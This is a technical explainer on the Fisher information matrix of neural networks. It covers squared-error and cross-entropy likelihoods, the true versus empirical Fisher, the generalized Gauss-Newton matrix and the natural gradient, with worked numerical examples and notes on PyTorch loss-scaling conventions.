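# The Fisher information matrix of a neural network: squared error, cross-entropy, and the empirical versus the true Fisher

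## What is a Fisher information matrix, and how does a neural network come to have one?

In statistics, Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about an unknown parameter of the distribution that produced it. It is named after Ronald Fisher, who made it part of the theory of maximum-likelihood estimation in the 1920s. Fisher information is a single number for a distribution with one parameter and a P × P matrix for a distribution with P parameters.

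In machine learning, the distribution comes from a neural network and the parameters are the network's weights. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) describes the matrix as a measure of the sensitivity of the model's output distribution to changes in its parameters. Researchers use it to choose better training steps, to find the weights that matter for a task a network has already learned, and to merge or compress trained networks. All of these uses depend on treating the network as a probability model, which is possible with both of the most common training losses, squared error and cross-entropy.

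### From a loss to a likelihood

A neural network is a function f(x, θ) that turns an input x into a vector of m outputs, where θ is one long vector of all the weights and biases. Training starts from N pairs (xₙ, yₙ) of inputs and targets and searches for a θ that makes the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ, θ)).

In regression, where the targets are real numbers, ℓ is usually the squared error ½‖y − f‖². In classification, the outputs are logits, which are unnormalized class scores. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The loss ℓ is then the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

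Squared error looks like a plain distance, with no probability in it. But suppose that each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The density of y is then (2π)^(−m/2) exp(−½‖y − f‖²), and its negative logarithm is

−log p(y | f) = ½‖y − f‖² + (m/2) log 2π.

The last term does not depend on θ, so any θ that minimizes the squared error also maximizes the likelihood of the targets. If a network outputs 3 where the target is 5, the squared error is 2 and the negative log-likelihood is about 2.92. The difference of 0.92 is the same for any output. In the 1996 conference paper *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, Amari set up a multilayer network this way, as a deterministic function plus normal noise.

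Cross-entropy is already a negative log-likelihood. The softmax probabilities define a categorical distribution over the classes. If they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61.

In both cases the network computes f(x, θ), a fixed rule turns that vector into an output distribution p(y | f), and the loss is the negative log of the probability or density at the target, up to a constant. Written in terms of the input and the weights, the output distribution is p(y | x, θ). *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) extends this to other losses by taking p(y | f) proportional to exp(−ℓ(y, f)). This works if the integral of exp(−ℓ) over y is finite and is the same for every f. If the integral varied with f, the normalizing constant would depend on θ, and the negative log-likelihood would no longer match the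 loss.

This interpretation does not require the assumed distribution to be correct. A network trained with squared error has no output for the noise variance, and its assumed value of 1 comes from the form of the loss, not from measurement. The Fisher matrix is computed under that assumption whether or not it matches the real noise.

### The score and the Fisher matrix

Three kinds of derivative recur from here on. The Jacobian J is the m × P matrix of first derivatives of the outputs: its entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ. A Hessian is the square matrix of second derivatives of a scalar function, and "the Hessian" with no further description means that of the training loss L(θ). The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters,

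s(y) = ∇ log p(y | x, θ).

For a training pair, the score at the observed target is minus the gradient that backpropagation computes for that example. The score is a function of y, so we can also evaluate it at a target that never occurred. For example, an image labeled "cat" also has a score for "dog", which points in the direction in weight space that would most quickly raise the log-probability of "dog".

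The true Fisher averages over all these possible targets, weighting each by the probability the network gives it:

F(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ E[ s(y) s(y)ᵀ ], with y ∼ p(y | xₙ, θ).

The outer product s sᵀ is a P × P matrix whose (i, j) entry is sᵢsⱼ. In the three-class example above, one input contributes 0.7 times the outer product for the first class, plus 0.2 times that for the second, plus 0.1 times that for the third, regardless of which label is correct. Each diagonal entry of F is the expected square of one parameter's score. For any direction v, vᵀFv is an average of the squares (vᵀs)², so it cannot be negative, which means F is positive semidefinite.

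A coin shows the definition at work with one parameter, the probability p of heads. The log-likelihood is log p for heads and log(1 − p) for tails, so the score is 1/p for heads and −1/(1 − p) for tails. The expected squared score is

p · 1/p² + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

This equals 4 for a fair coin, its lowest value, and about 11.1 for a coin with p = 0.9. *A Tutorial on Fisher Information* (Ly, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) uses the same coin to explain the word "information". Over n independent tosses the information is n times as large, and for large n the standard error of the best estimate of p is roughly one over the square root of the total information. For a fair coin, the worst case, it takes 25 tosses to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

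### Why the average over inputs uses the training data

The definition draws the targets y from the model but takes the inputs x from the data set, because the network has no model of the inputs. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, writes the learned joint density as p(y | x, θ) p(x), where p(x) is the distribution of the data and doesn't depend on the weights θ. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to θ therefore removes p(x), so the score of the joint model equals the score of y given x. p(x) still determines how the Fisher matrix is averaged over inputs.

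Nobody knows p(x) for photographs or sentences, and even when p(x) is known, the average over it can rarely be computed exactly. Martens points out that Amari could compute it for a network with no hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, but that no one had shown how to do the same in high dimensions for networks with hidden layers. Researchers usually average over the N training inputs instead.

The terminology is easy to confuse because some writers reserve "true Fisher" for the average over the unknown p(x) and call the version above "empirical", since its inputs are a finite sample. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics*, for example, calls it the "expected empirical" Fisher, and uses "observed empirical" for the version whose targets also come from the data. Here, "true Fisher" means the version with training inputs and targets from the model.

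### Two equal forms, and what the proofs need

Under the model, the score has mean zero. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) gives the proof line by line. Fix an input, write p for p(y | x, θ), and use the fact that ∇ log p = ∇p / p:

E[s] = ∫ p · (∇p / p) dy = ∫ ∇p dy = ∇ ∫ p dy = ∇ 1 = 0.

For a categorical distribution, a sum replaces the integral. The third step exchanges a derivative and an integral, which is valid for Gaussian and softmax outputs but fails for some distributions, such as a uniform distribution whose endpoint is the parameter. Grosse (2021) explains intuitively why the score has mean zero in *Chapter 3* of a set of course notes on neural network training. If the data come from the model at θ, then θ maximizes the expected log-likelihood, and the gradient at a maximum is zero. Since the mean is zero, the expected outer product of the score is also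 its covariance.

A second derivative gives the other form of the matrix. Differentiating ∇p / p once more yields

∇² log p = ∇²p / p − s sᵀ.

Under the model, the expectation of the first term is ∫ ∇²p dy = ∇² 1 = 0, by the same cancellation as before. Hence

E[ s sᵀ ] = −E[ ∇² log p(y | x, θ) ].

Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, call the left side the type-I Fisher and the right side the type-II Fisher. The type-I form needs only first derivatives. The type-II form relates F to the curvature of the loss. Since the loss is −log p up to a constant, F is the average Hessian of the training loss when targets sampled from the model replace the real ones. (Martens mistakenly prints this last relation with a minus sign in front.) Because θ affects the output distribution only through f, both forms factor further into Jacobians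 on either side of a small m × m matrix.

Both proofs require the p that weights the average to cancel the p in the denominator of ∇p / p. If the targets follow some other distribution q, the integral becomes ∫ q · (∇p / p) dy, nothing cancels, and neither identity holds in general. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) accordingly identifies the expectation over the model's distribution as the key feature of the matrix. A popular shortcut, described in *Complete-SVD* (2026), uses the observed label in place of that expectation, so the identities are no longer guaranteed.

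The coin shows this failure if we describe it by its log-odds η = log(p/(1 − p)), as a two-class network would. With y = 1 for heads and y = 0 for tails, the score is y − p, and the second derivative of the log-likelihood is −p(1 − p) for either outcome. If p = 0.8 and the tosses come from the model, the mean score is 0, and the expected squared score and the expected negative second derivative are both 0.16. If the real coin is fair and we average over its tosses instead, while the model keeps p = 0.8, the mean score becomes −0.3 and the mean squared score becomes 0.34. The negative second derivative stays at 0.16, so it still gives the Fisher information, but the mean squared score does not.

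For the same coin, the Fisher information about η is 0.16, while the information about p is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 6.25. The values differ because a unit change in η is not the same as a unit change in p.

### The Fisher as a local measure of distance

What does not depend on the choice of parameter is how far apart two distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(y) − log q(y)] with y drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. To compare a network's predictions at θ with those at θ + d, for a small change d in the weights, expand the second log-likelihood around θ:

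log p(y | x, θ + d) ≈ log p(y | x, θ) + sᵀd + ½ dᵀ(∇² log p)d.

Subtract this from log p(y | x, θ) and take the expectation under the model at θ. The first-order term disappears because the score has mean zero. The second-order term contains the expected negative Hessian, which is the Fisher. Averaging over the training inputs gives

average KL = ½ dᵀF d + terms of third order in d.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, but Martens notes that swapping the two distributions leaves the second-order term unchanged. For the coin, moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 produces a divergence of 0.00020, and moving it from 0.90 to 0.91 produces 0.00059. The second-order term alone gives 0.00020 and 0.00056. The same step changes the distribution almost three times as much near the end of the range as in the middle.

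Grosse argues that this, more than the covariance formula from statistics textbooks, is the right way to think about the Fisher. On this view, F assigns zero length to a direction in weight space when a small step along it leaves the predictions on the training inputs unchanged to first order. For example, in a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an incoming value z, one can double the weights and bias going into a unit and halve the weights coming out of it without changing any prediction. A small rescaling of the same kind is a step d with dᵀF d = 0 to leading order, even though the individual weights change. The thesis on calibration spreads uncertainty about the weights over the null space of the Fisher, which is the set of all such zero-length directions.

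### The natural gradient

Ordinary gradient descent updates θ to θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size. A preconditioner is a matrix B whose inverse multiplies the gradient, which changes the update to θ − αB⁻¹∇L(θ). Choosing B = F gives the natural gradient, F⁻¹∇L. *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) is usually cited as the origin, although the 1996 conference paper already contains the definition. Grosse derives the natural gradient by finding the step d that minimizes the linearized loss plus a penalty on the change in predictions, ∇Lᵀd + (λ/2) dᵀF d. The minimizing step is d = −(1/λ)F⁻¹∇L. If the penalty is instead the squared length of d, the same calculation gives ordinary gradient descent. When F has no inverse, as with the ReLU directions above, people commonly add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

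For a coin that has landed heads in a fraction h of its tosses, the gradient of the average loss with respect to p is −(h − p)/(p(1 − p)). If h is strictly between 0 and 1, this gradient grows without limit in magnitude as p approaches 0 or 1. Multiplying it by the inverse Fisher, p(1 − p), leaves −(h − p), so a natural-gradient step with α = 1 moves p exactly to h from any starting point between 0 and 1.

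## How is the matrix derived from the network's output distribution?

For a network with P weights, the Fisher information matrix is defined as an average of P × P outer products over all possible targets. The calculation is much smaller in practice because the weights affect the output distribution only through the network's m outputs.

### Taking the Jacobian out of the expectation

Fix one input x and let g(y) = ∇_f log p(y | f) be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the outputs, a vector of length m. By the chain rule, the score is

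s(y) = Jᵀ g(y).

Backpropagation computes this product by starting with g(y) at the output and working back through the layers. J depends on x and θ but not on y, so it comes out of the expectation:

E[ s sᵀ ] = E[ Jᵀ g gᵀ J ] = Jᵀ E[ g gᵀ ] J.

The m × m matrix in the middle, F_R = E[ g(y) g(y)ᵀ ], is the output-space Fisher. It is the Fisher matrix of the distribution p(y | f) when the outputs f themselves are the parameters. Averaging over the training inputs gives

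F = (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ F_R(fₙ) Jₙ.

Martens credits this formula to Park and colleagues (2000).

The formula separates the network from the loss. J depends on the architecture and the weights but not on the loss. F_R depends only on the form of the output distribution and the current value of f. It is the identity matrix for squared error and a simple function of the predicted probabilities for cross-entropy. If d is a small change in the weights, Jd is the resulting change in the outputs, to first order. The squared length dᵀF d is the average of (Jd)ᵀF_R(Jd), so F_R measures how much a change in the outputs changes the distribution.

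The second-derivative form of the Fisher leads to the same place. Differentiating log p twice with respect to θ gives

∇² log p = Jᵀ (∇_f² log p) J + Σⱼ gⱼ ∇²fⱼ,

where ∇²fⱼ is the P × P matrix of second derivatives of the j-th output. Under the model, g has mean zero, for the same reason that the score does. The sum over j therefore vanishes in expectation, and F_R = −E[ ∇_f² log p ]. F is an expected Hessian, yet it contains no second derivatives of the network.

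### Size and rank

For a regression network with a million weights and ten outputs, F has 10¹² entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The Jacobian for one input has ten million entries, or 40 megabytes, and F_R has only 100 entries. There is little reason to build F itself if the computation can use these factors instead.

The factors also limit the rank of F. Each product JᵀF_R J has at most the rank of F_R, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so F has rank at most N times the rank of F_R, which is at most Nm. With 50,000 training examples, the network above has a Fisher matrix of rank at most 500,000, so at least half a million independent directions in weight space have zero length. The ReLU rescalings described earlier are special cases, but zero-length directions arise in any architecture with more weights than the Nm outputs on the training set.

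### The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix

Researchers in second-order optimization arrived at almost the same formula from the Hessian of the training loss. Newton's method approximates the loss by a quadratic function whose curvature is the Hessian H, and steps to the point where the gradient of that quadratic is zero. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, give the usual objection that H can have negative eigenvalues for a neural network, in which case the step can increase the loss.

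The chain rule splits the Hessian in two:

H = (1/N) Σₙ [ Jₙᵀ (∇_f² ℓ) Jₙ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂fⱼ) ∇²fⱼ ].

For squared error, ∇_f² ℓ is the identity and ∂ℓ/∂fⱼ is the j-th entry of the residual, f − y. The classical Gauss-Newton method drops the sum over j, which leaves the average of JᵀJ. Schraudolph (2002) extended the idea to any loss that is convex in f. The result is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN:

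GGN = (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ (∇_f² ℓ(yₙ, fₙ)) Jₙ.

Another way to get the GGN is to replace f by its linear approximation in θ at the current weights and take the exact Hessian of the resulting loss. If f is linear in its parameters, as in linear or logistic regression, the GGN therefore equals the Hessian. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states this as a proposition. Since ℓ is convex in f, the GGN is always positive semidefinite.

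A network with two weights shows how the GGN and the Hessian can differ. Let f = w₂ relu(w₁x) with squared-error loss ½(f − y)², one training pair x = 1 and y = 4, and both weights equal to 1. The output is 1, the residual is −3 and the loss is 4.5. The Jacobian is (1, 1), so all four entries of the GGN are 1. The matrix of second derivatives of f has 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Multiplying this matrix by the residual and adding the GGN gives the Hessian, which has 1 on the diagonal and −2 off it. Its eigenvalues are 3 and −1.

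The negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which both weights grow together, which is also the direction of steepest descent. If both weights increase by t, the two quadratic approximations are

- with the Hessian, 4.5 − 6t − t²;
- with the GGN, 4.5 − 6t + 2t² = ½(3 − 2t)².

The Hessian's quadratic falls without limit, although a squared error is never negative. Its only stationary point is at t = −3, so Newton's method sets both weights to −2. This switches the ReLU off and raises the loss to 8. The GGN's quadratic has its minimum at t = 1.5, where the true loss is about 2.5. The true loss reaches its minimum of 0 at t = 1. Martens cites a result by Chen (2011) that explains why the GGN does better here. For squared error with one output, the GGN is the only matrix whose quadratic approximation is never negative and equals zero on a set of dimension P − 1. The true loss of one example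 is also zero on a set of that dimension.

### When the GGN equals the Fisher

The formulas for F and the GGN differ only in the middle matrix. F uses F_R, an average over targets drawn from the model, while the GGN uses ∇_f² ℓ at the observed target. F and the GGN are equal if ∇_f² ℓ does not depend on the target, which is true for a large class of output distributions.

An exponential family is a set of distributions whose log-density has the form

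log p(y | f) = fᵀT(y) − A(f) + log h(y).

Here T(y) is a fixed vector of statistics of y, h(y) is a factor that does not involve f, and A(f) is the normalizing term that makes the density integrate to 1. The vector f holds the natural parameters. It multiplies T(y) linearly, so that term disappears after two derivatives, and

∇_f² ℓ = −∇_f² log p(y | f) = ∇²A(f).

The Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's output, ∇_f² ℓ = ∇²A(f), does not depend on the target y. Averaging it over targets drawn from the model therefore leaves it unchanged, so F_R = ∇_f² ℓ for every input and GGN = F. This equality is exact and holds at any θ, including at the start of training, when the predictions are poor.

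Both standard losses satisfy the condition. The natural parameter of a Gaussian with variance fixed at 1 is its mean, with T(y) = y and A(f) = ½‖f‖². The natural parameters of a categorical distribution are the logits, with T(y) the one-hot vector for the class and A(f) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) attribute the squared-error case of this result to Heskes (2000), the cross-entropy case to Pascanu and Bengio, and the general case to Martens. They add that statisticians knew it earlier through Fisher scoring, a maximum-likelihood method that replaces the Hessian in Newton's method with the Fisher. In *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013), Pascanu and Bengio concluded that Hessian-free optimization, which its inventor had presented as an approximate Newton method using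 the GGN, was already a form of natural gradient descent.

The condition on f matters. Suppose that a regression network has two outputs, the mean μ and the logarithm of the variance, u = log σ². Apart from a constant, its loss is

ℓ = u/2 + ½(y − μ)² e^(−u).

The second derivative with respect to u is ½(y − μ)² e^(−u), which depends on y. Its average under the model is ½, so the corresponding entry of F_R is fixed at ½, while the entry in the Hessian of ℓ can be near zero or very large. The loss also isn't jointly convex in (μ, u), because the determinant of its 2 × 2 Hessian is −½(y − μ)² e^(−2u), which is negative unless μ = y. The GGN formula can therefore produce negative curvature, while the Fisher stays positive semidefinite. If the network instead parameterizes the same Gaussian by μ/σ² and 1/σ², which are the natural parameters up to a constant factor, the GGN and the Fisher are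 equal again.

### Whether the softmax belongs to the network or the loss

The GGN also depends on where the network ends and the loss begins, because only the network is replaced by its linear approximation. In a softmax classifier, the network can output the logits f, with the softmax included in the loss, or it can output probabilities, with −log of the correct class's probability as the loss. Both choices give the same predictions and a loss that is convex in the network's outputs.

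The coin from earlier, with log-odds η and p = 0.8, shows the effect. If η is the output, the GGN is 0.16 for either outcome, the same as the Fisher information. If p is the output, the Jacobian is dp/dη = p(1 − p) = 0.16, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1/p² for heads and 1/(1 − p)² for tails. The GGN becomes

- for heads, 0.16²/0.8² = 0.04;
- for tails, 0.16²/0.2² = 0.64.

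Each value equals the squared score at the observed outcome, not the Fisher information. With more classes, putting the softmax in the network likewise turns the GGN into the empirical Fisher, but it leaves the true Fisher unchanged. In the coin example, when p is the output, F_R is the coin's information about p, which is 6.25, so the true Fisher is still 0.16² × 6.25 = 0.16.

This can cause errors in code. Many classifiers end in a log-softmax layer, which outputs log-probabilities. If a program counts that layer as part of the network, the remaining loss is the negative of the output for the labelled class. This loss is linear in the outputs, so its second derivatives are zero, and so is the GGN.

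Kunstner and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which the whole network counts as part of the loss and the remaining "network" just outputs θ. Nothing is linearized, so the GGN is the full Hessian. Martens reports that Schraudolph advised moving as much of the computation as possible into the loss while keeping the loss convex in its inputs. For classification, this means including the softmax in the loss. Kunstner and colleagues call the split between network and loss "canonical" when the network's outputs are natural parameters, and from here on "the GGN" means the matrix for that split.

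### What the GGN leaves out in a ReLU network

The term that separates the Hessian from the GGN contains the second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. These do not generally vanish for ReLU networks, even though a ReLU is a straight line on either side of its kink. In an early draft of his article, Martens mistakenly concludes that they do, and that the Hessian and the GGN therefore coincide for such networks wherever the Hessian exists.

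The two-weight network above is a counterexample. When w₁x is positive, f = w₁w₂x, which is linear in each weight separately but not in both together. The second derivatives ∂²f/∂w₁² and ∂²f/∂w₂² are zero, but the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂w₁∂w₂ is x, which is why the off-diagonal elements of the Hessian were −2 instead of 1.

Martens corrected the claim in the final version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020. That version splits the missing curvature into a part from bends in the activation functions and a part from the interaction between layers. Only the activation part is zero for ReLU networks. The interaction part is present even in a network with no activation functions. For such linear networks with squared error, *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) shows that the missing curvature lies entirely in the blocks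 of the Hessian that pair the weights of two different layers. The blocks for a single layer do not depend on the targets.

Botev and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks, the Hessian and the GGN have the same diagonal blocks, which pair each layer's weights with themselves. The blocks match because, with all the other layers fixed, f is linear in one layer's weights until some unit switches on or off. The two matrices therefore have the same diagonal and the same trace. In the example, both traces are 2, although the eigenvalues are 3 and −1 for the Hessian and 2 and 0 for the GGN. Since the trace of the GGN is never negative, the eigenvalues of the Hessian cannot all be negative, and Botev and colleagues conclude that the loss of a ReLU network has no smooth, strict local maximum.

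Their proof covers plain feedforward networks. If an architecture multiplies two activations together, even the single-layer blocks can differ. For example, if one layer computes w₁x and w₂x and the network outputs their product f, then ∂²f/∂w₁∂w₂ = x² lies within that layer's block. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026), which studies second derivatives with respect to activations, also notes that ReLU units do not guarantee that the gap vanishes when a network combines its branches nonlinearly.

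### How far the Fisher is from the Hessian

The missing term is a sum of second derivatives of f, each multiplied by an entry of ∂ℓ/∂f. For squared error and cross-entropy that vector is the residual, so the gap should be small when the predictions are close to the targets. Kunstner and colleagues make this precise. Let ‖·‖ be the spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and suppose that ‖∇²fⱼ‖ ≤ β for every output and every training input. Then, with averages in place of their sums,

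‖H − F‖ ≤ (β/N) Σₙ Σⱼ |∂ℓ/∂fⱼ|.

The proof takes one step: the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and no term is larger than β |∂ℓ/∂fⱼ|. (An intermediate line of the published proof puts the absolute value outside the sum, which fails if residuals of opposite sign cancel. The final bound still holds.)

The published proposition has the square of the norm on the left-hand side, but the proof bounds the norm itself, and the squared version is false. In the two-weight example, H − F has zeros on the diagonal and −3 off it, so its norm is 3. The absolute residual is 3 and β is 1, so the correct bound holds with equality. The squared version would require 9 ≤ 3. (Removing the ReLU changes nothing at this point, and makes β = 1 valid for all weights.)

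In deeper networks, the bound applies only near the current θ. With a third weight, f = w₁w₂w₃x, and the mixed derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is w₃x. This grows with w₃, so no single β works for all values of the weights.

With squared error, F_R stays equal to the identity as the residuals shrink, so the Hessian's curvature comes increasingly from the GGN. With cross-entropy, F_R shrinks too. If a two-class network with one log-odds output gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the residual is 0.01 in absolute value and F_R is 0.0099. At 0.999, they are 0.001 and 0.000999. The GGN and the residual term of the Hessian therefore approach zero at the same rate, and their ratio depends on the network's derivatives, not on how well it fits. As a result, the difference between the Fisher and the Hessian can be small in absolute terms but still a large fraction of the Hessian.

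Although the GGN omits part of the Hessian's curvature, Schraudolph, Martens, and Vinyals and Povey all found that it worked much better than the Hessian for training neural networks. Martens offers a speculative explanation. The sign of the omitted term depends on which side of the target each prediction falls, which can change from one step to the next, while each example's contribution to the GGN is never negative and so cannot cancel another's. Later theory on very wide networks gives this some support. Under certain conditions on the architecture and the initial weights, such a network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training, so the second derivatives that the GGN omits have little effect.

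## What does the matrix look like for squared error?

For squared error, the formula F = (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ F_R(fₙ) Jₙ simplifies because F_R is a constant multiple of the identity matrix.

Suppose that each target is Gaussian with mean f, and that the noise is independent across the m coordinates with the same fixed variance σ². The log-likelihood is

log p(y | f) = −‖y − f‖²/(2σ²) − (m/2) log(2πσ²).

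Its gradient with respect to f is (y − f)/σ², so the score is

s(y) = Jᵀ(y − f)/σ².

When y comes from the model, y − f is the noise itself, whose covariance is σ²I. Therefore

F_R = E[(y − f)(y − f)ᵀ]/σ⁴ = σ²I/σ⁴ = I/σ²,

and

F = (1/N) Σₙ JₙᵀJₙ/σ².

The diagonal entry for one weight is the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to that weight, averaged over the inputs and divided by σ².

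This formula contains neither the targets nor the errors. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the Jacobian is (1, 1), so with σ² = 1 every entry of F is 1, whether the target is 4 or 400. Shuffling or deleting the targets would not change F at a given θ. They affect F only by determining which weights training arrives at.

F_R is also the same for every input. In *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, Soen and Sun (2024) list its largest eigenvalue as 1 for a Gaussian with unit variance. For a categorical distribution, they give an upper bound that depends on the predicted probabilities.

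The KL divergence between two Gaussians with means f and f′ and the same variance σ² is exactly ‖f − f′‖²/(2σ²), so the approximation ½dᵀF d is inexact only when Jd differs from the true change in the outputs. If the network is linear in its weights, the approximation is exact for steps of any size.

### An example with two data points

Take the model f = θx with a single weight θ, the data points (1, 1) and (2, 5), and σ² = 1. The Jacobian at each input is x, so

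F = (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5

at every θ. The definition gives the same result. At x = 2, for example, the model draws y = 2θ + ε, where ε is standard normal. The score is 2ε, and its expected square is 4.

The average loss is ¼[(θ − 1)² + (2θ − 5)²]. Its second derivative equals the Fisher, 2.5, because the model is linear in its weight. The loss is smallest at θ = 2.2, where the residuals are 1.2 and −0.6. At θ = 0 they are −1 and −5. The Fisher is 2.5 at both values of θ, but the empirical Fisher, which uses the observed targets, changes with θ.

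F is an average over the two points, so their total information about θ is 2 × 2.5 = 5. If the noise has variance 1, the standard error of the least-squares estimate is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

### The variance as a convention

Squared error fixes σ² by assumption, so *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models* (2025) derives the matrix for a "fictitious" σ. The value of σ does not affect which weights fit best, because it only scales the squared error by a constant. Dividing F by σ² leaves its eigenvectors and the ratios between its entries unchanged, so weights ranked by their diagonal entries keep the same order. The natural gradient is also unchanged if the gradient comes from the same negative log-likelihood, because the gradient and F then both contain the factor 1/σ².

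The scale does matter for methods that add something to F. For example, the Laplace approximation replaces the Bayesian posterior over the weights with a Gaussian whose inverse covariance is NF plus the inverse covariance of the prior. Suppose the prior on θ in the two-point example has variance 1. The posterior variance is then 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17, for σ² = 1 and 1/(50 + 1), or about 0.02, for σ² = 0.1, although the data and the fitted line are the same.

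### The factor of two in software

PyTorch's squared-error loss, MSELoss, omits the factor ½. Up to an additive constant, ‖y − f‖² is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with variance ½, so F_R becomes 2I and the Fisher doubles.

By default, MSELoss also averages over the m output coordinates. Each example then contributes ‖y − f‖²/m, which corresponds to a variance of m/2 and gives F_R = (2/m)I. Compared with the loss ½‖y − f‖², the matrix is twice as large for a network with one output and one fifth as large for a network with ten. The matrices are equal for two outputs, so a test on a two-output network would not reveal the discrepancy.

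The two-point example gives these values under four conventions:

| Loss | F_R | Matrix in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ½‖y − f‖², averaged over examples | I | 2.5 |
| ½‖y − f‖², summed over examples | I | 5 |
| MSELoss, "sum" option | 2I | 10 |
| MSELoss, default "mean" option | (2/m)I | 5 |

Kunstner and colleagues use the second convention. It agrees with the fourth here only because there are two examples and one output.

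Dangel and colleagues recommend keeping the loss for one example separate from the factor that multiplies the sum over examples. They always write the loss for one example as ½‖y − f‖². The factor is 2 for the "sum" option and 2/(Nm) for "mean".

This separation also helps when a program estimates the Fisher from sampled targets. With the "sum" option, the gradient of MSELoss with respect to f is 2(f − y), so targets drawn with variance 1 give an expected outer product of 4I. The correct value for this loss is 2I, which requires targets with variance ½. Dangel and colleagues instead sample with variance 1, which matches the squared-error loss with a factor of ½, and keep the 2 in the separate factor.

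If the gradient and the Fisher both come from the same loss, any constant factor cancels in the natural gradient. If one includes the ½ and the other does not, every step is twice or half its intended length.

### Correlated noise and other kinds of noise

The noise may also have a known covariance matrix Σ, with different variances for different outputs or correlations between them. The score is then JᵀΣ⁻¹(y − f), and

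F_R = Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹,

so F is the average of JᵀΣ⁻¹J. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) derives this formula for a Σ that does not depend on the weights, then sets Σ = σ²I and recovers JᵀJ/σ².

If the noise in two outputs has variances 1 and 100, a change in the second output counts for a hundredth as much as an equal change in the first. If the noise is correlated, it also matters whether the outputs change in the same direction or in opposite directions. With both variances equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.9, raising both outputs by 1 has a squared length of about 1.05 under Σ⁻¹, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has a squared length of 20. The noise often moves both outputs together, so a joint shift is hard to distinguish from noise.

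F is also proportional to the average of JᵀJ for some non-Gaussian noise. Martens cites a result by Park and colleagues (2000) that this holds whenever the noise is independent across coordinates and has the same density c(y − f) in each. The choice of c changes only the constant of proportionality.

The Fisher and the GGN differ for absolute error, for example. For one output, |y − f| is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Laplace distribution with density ½e^(−|y − f|). The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to f is 1 or −1, so F_R = 1 and F is the average of JᵀJ, the same as for squared error with σ² = 1. The second derivative of |y − f| is zero wherever it exists, so the GGN is zero. The two matrices can differ because the Laplace distribution with an unknown center is not an exponential family.

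### When the network predicts the variance too

Many regression networks have a second output for the variance, which lets them express more uncertainty at some inputs than at others. Let the outputs be the mean μ and u = log σ², and write z = (y − μ)/σ, which is standard normal under the model. The derivatives of the log-likelihood are z/σ with respect to μ and (z² − 1)/2 with respect to u. Since E[z²] = 1, E[z³] = 0 and E[z⁴] = 3, the entries of F_R are

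- for μ, E[z²]/σ² = 1/σ²;
- for u, E[(z² − 1)²]/4 = (3 − 2 + 1)/4 = ½;
- for μ and u together, E[z³ − z]/(2σ) = 0.

Hence F_R = diag(1/σ², ½), and

F = (1/N) Σₙ [ ∇μₙ∇μₙᵀ/σₙ² + ½ ∇uₙ∇uₙᵀ ],

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. Second derivatives lead to the same matrix. *Mixed Latent Position Cluster Models for Networks* (2026), which is not about neural networks, lists them for a Gaussian with the same two parameters: −1/σ² for the mean, −(y − μ)²/(2σ²) for the log-variance and −(y − μ)/σ² for the mixed term. Their expectations are −1/σ², −½ and 0.

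F_R still doesn't depend on the targets, but it now varies from input to input. A given change in the predicted mean counts 100 times as much where the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 as where it is 1.

The second entry of F_R is ½ if the network outputs log σ², 2 if it outputs log σ and 2/σ² if it outputs σ. The Jacobian also changes, and the two changes cancel, so all three choices give the same F for the weights if the network represents the same distributions.

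### Why the GGN fails here and the Fisher does not

As the previous section showed, the Hessian of this loss with respect to μ and u has a negative determinant, and therefore a negative eigenvalue, whenever y differs from μ. A continuous target almost never equals the prediction exactly, so this happens for practically every training example and leaves the GGN undefined for these outputs. Martens describes this Hessian as indefinite "for certain settings" and gives the example y = 2, μ = 0 and u = 0, where the eigenvalues are about 3.56 and −0.56. Martens recommends replacing the loss Hessian with F_R, which gives the true Fisher, or converting the outputs to natural parameters first.

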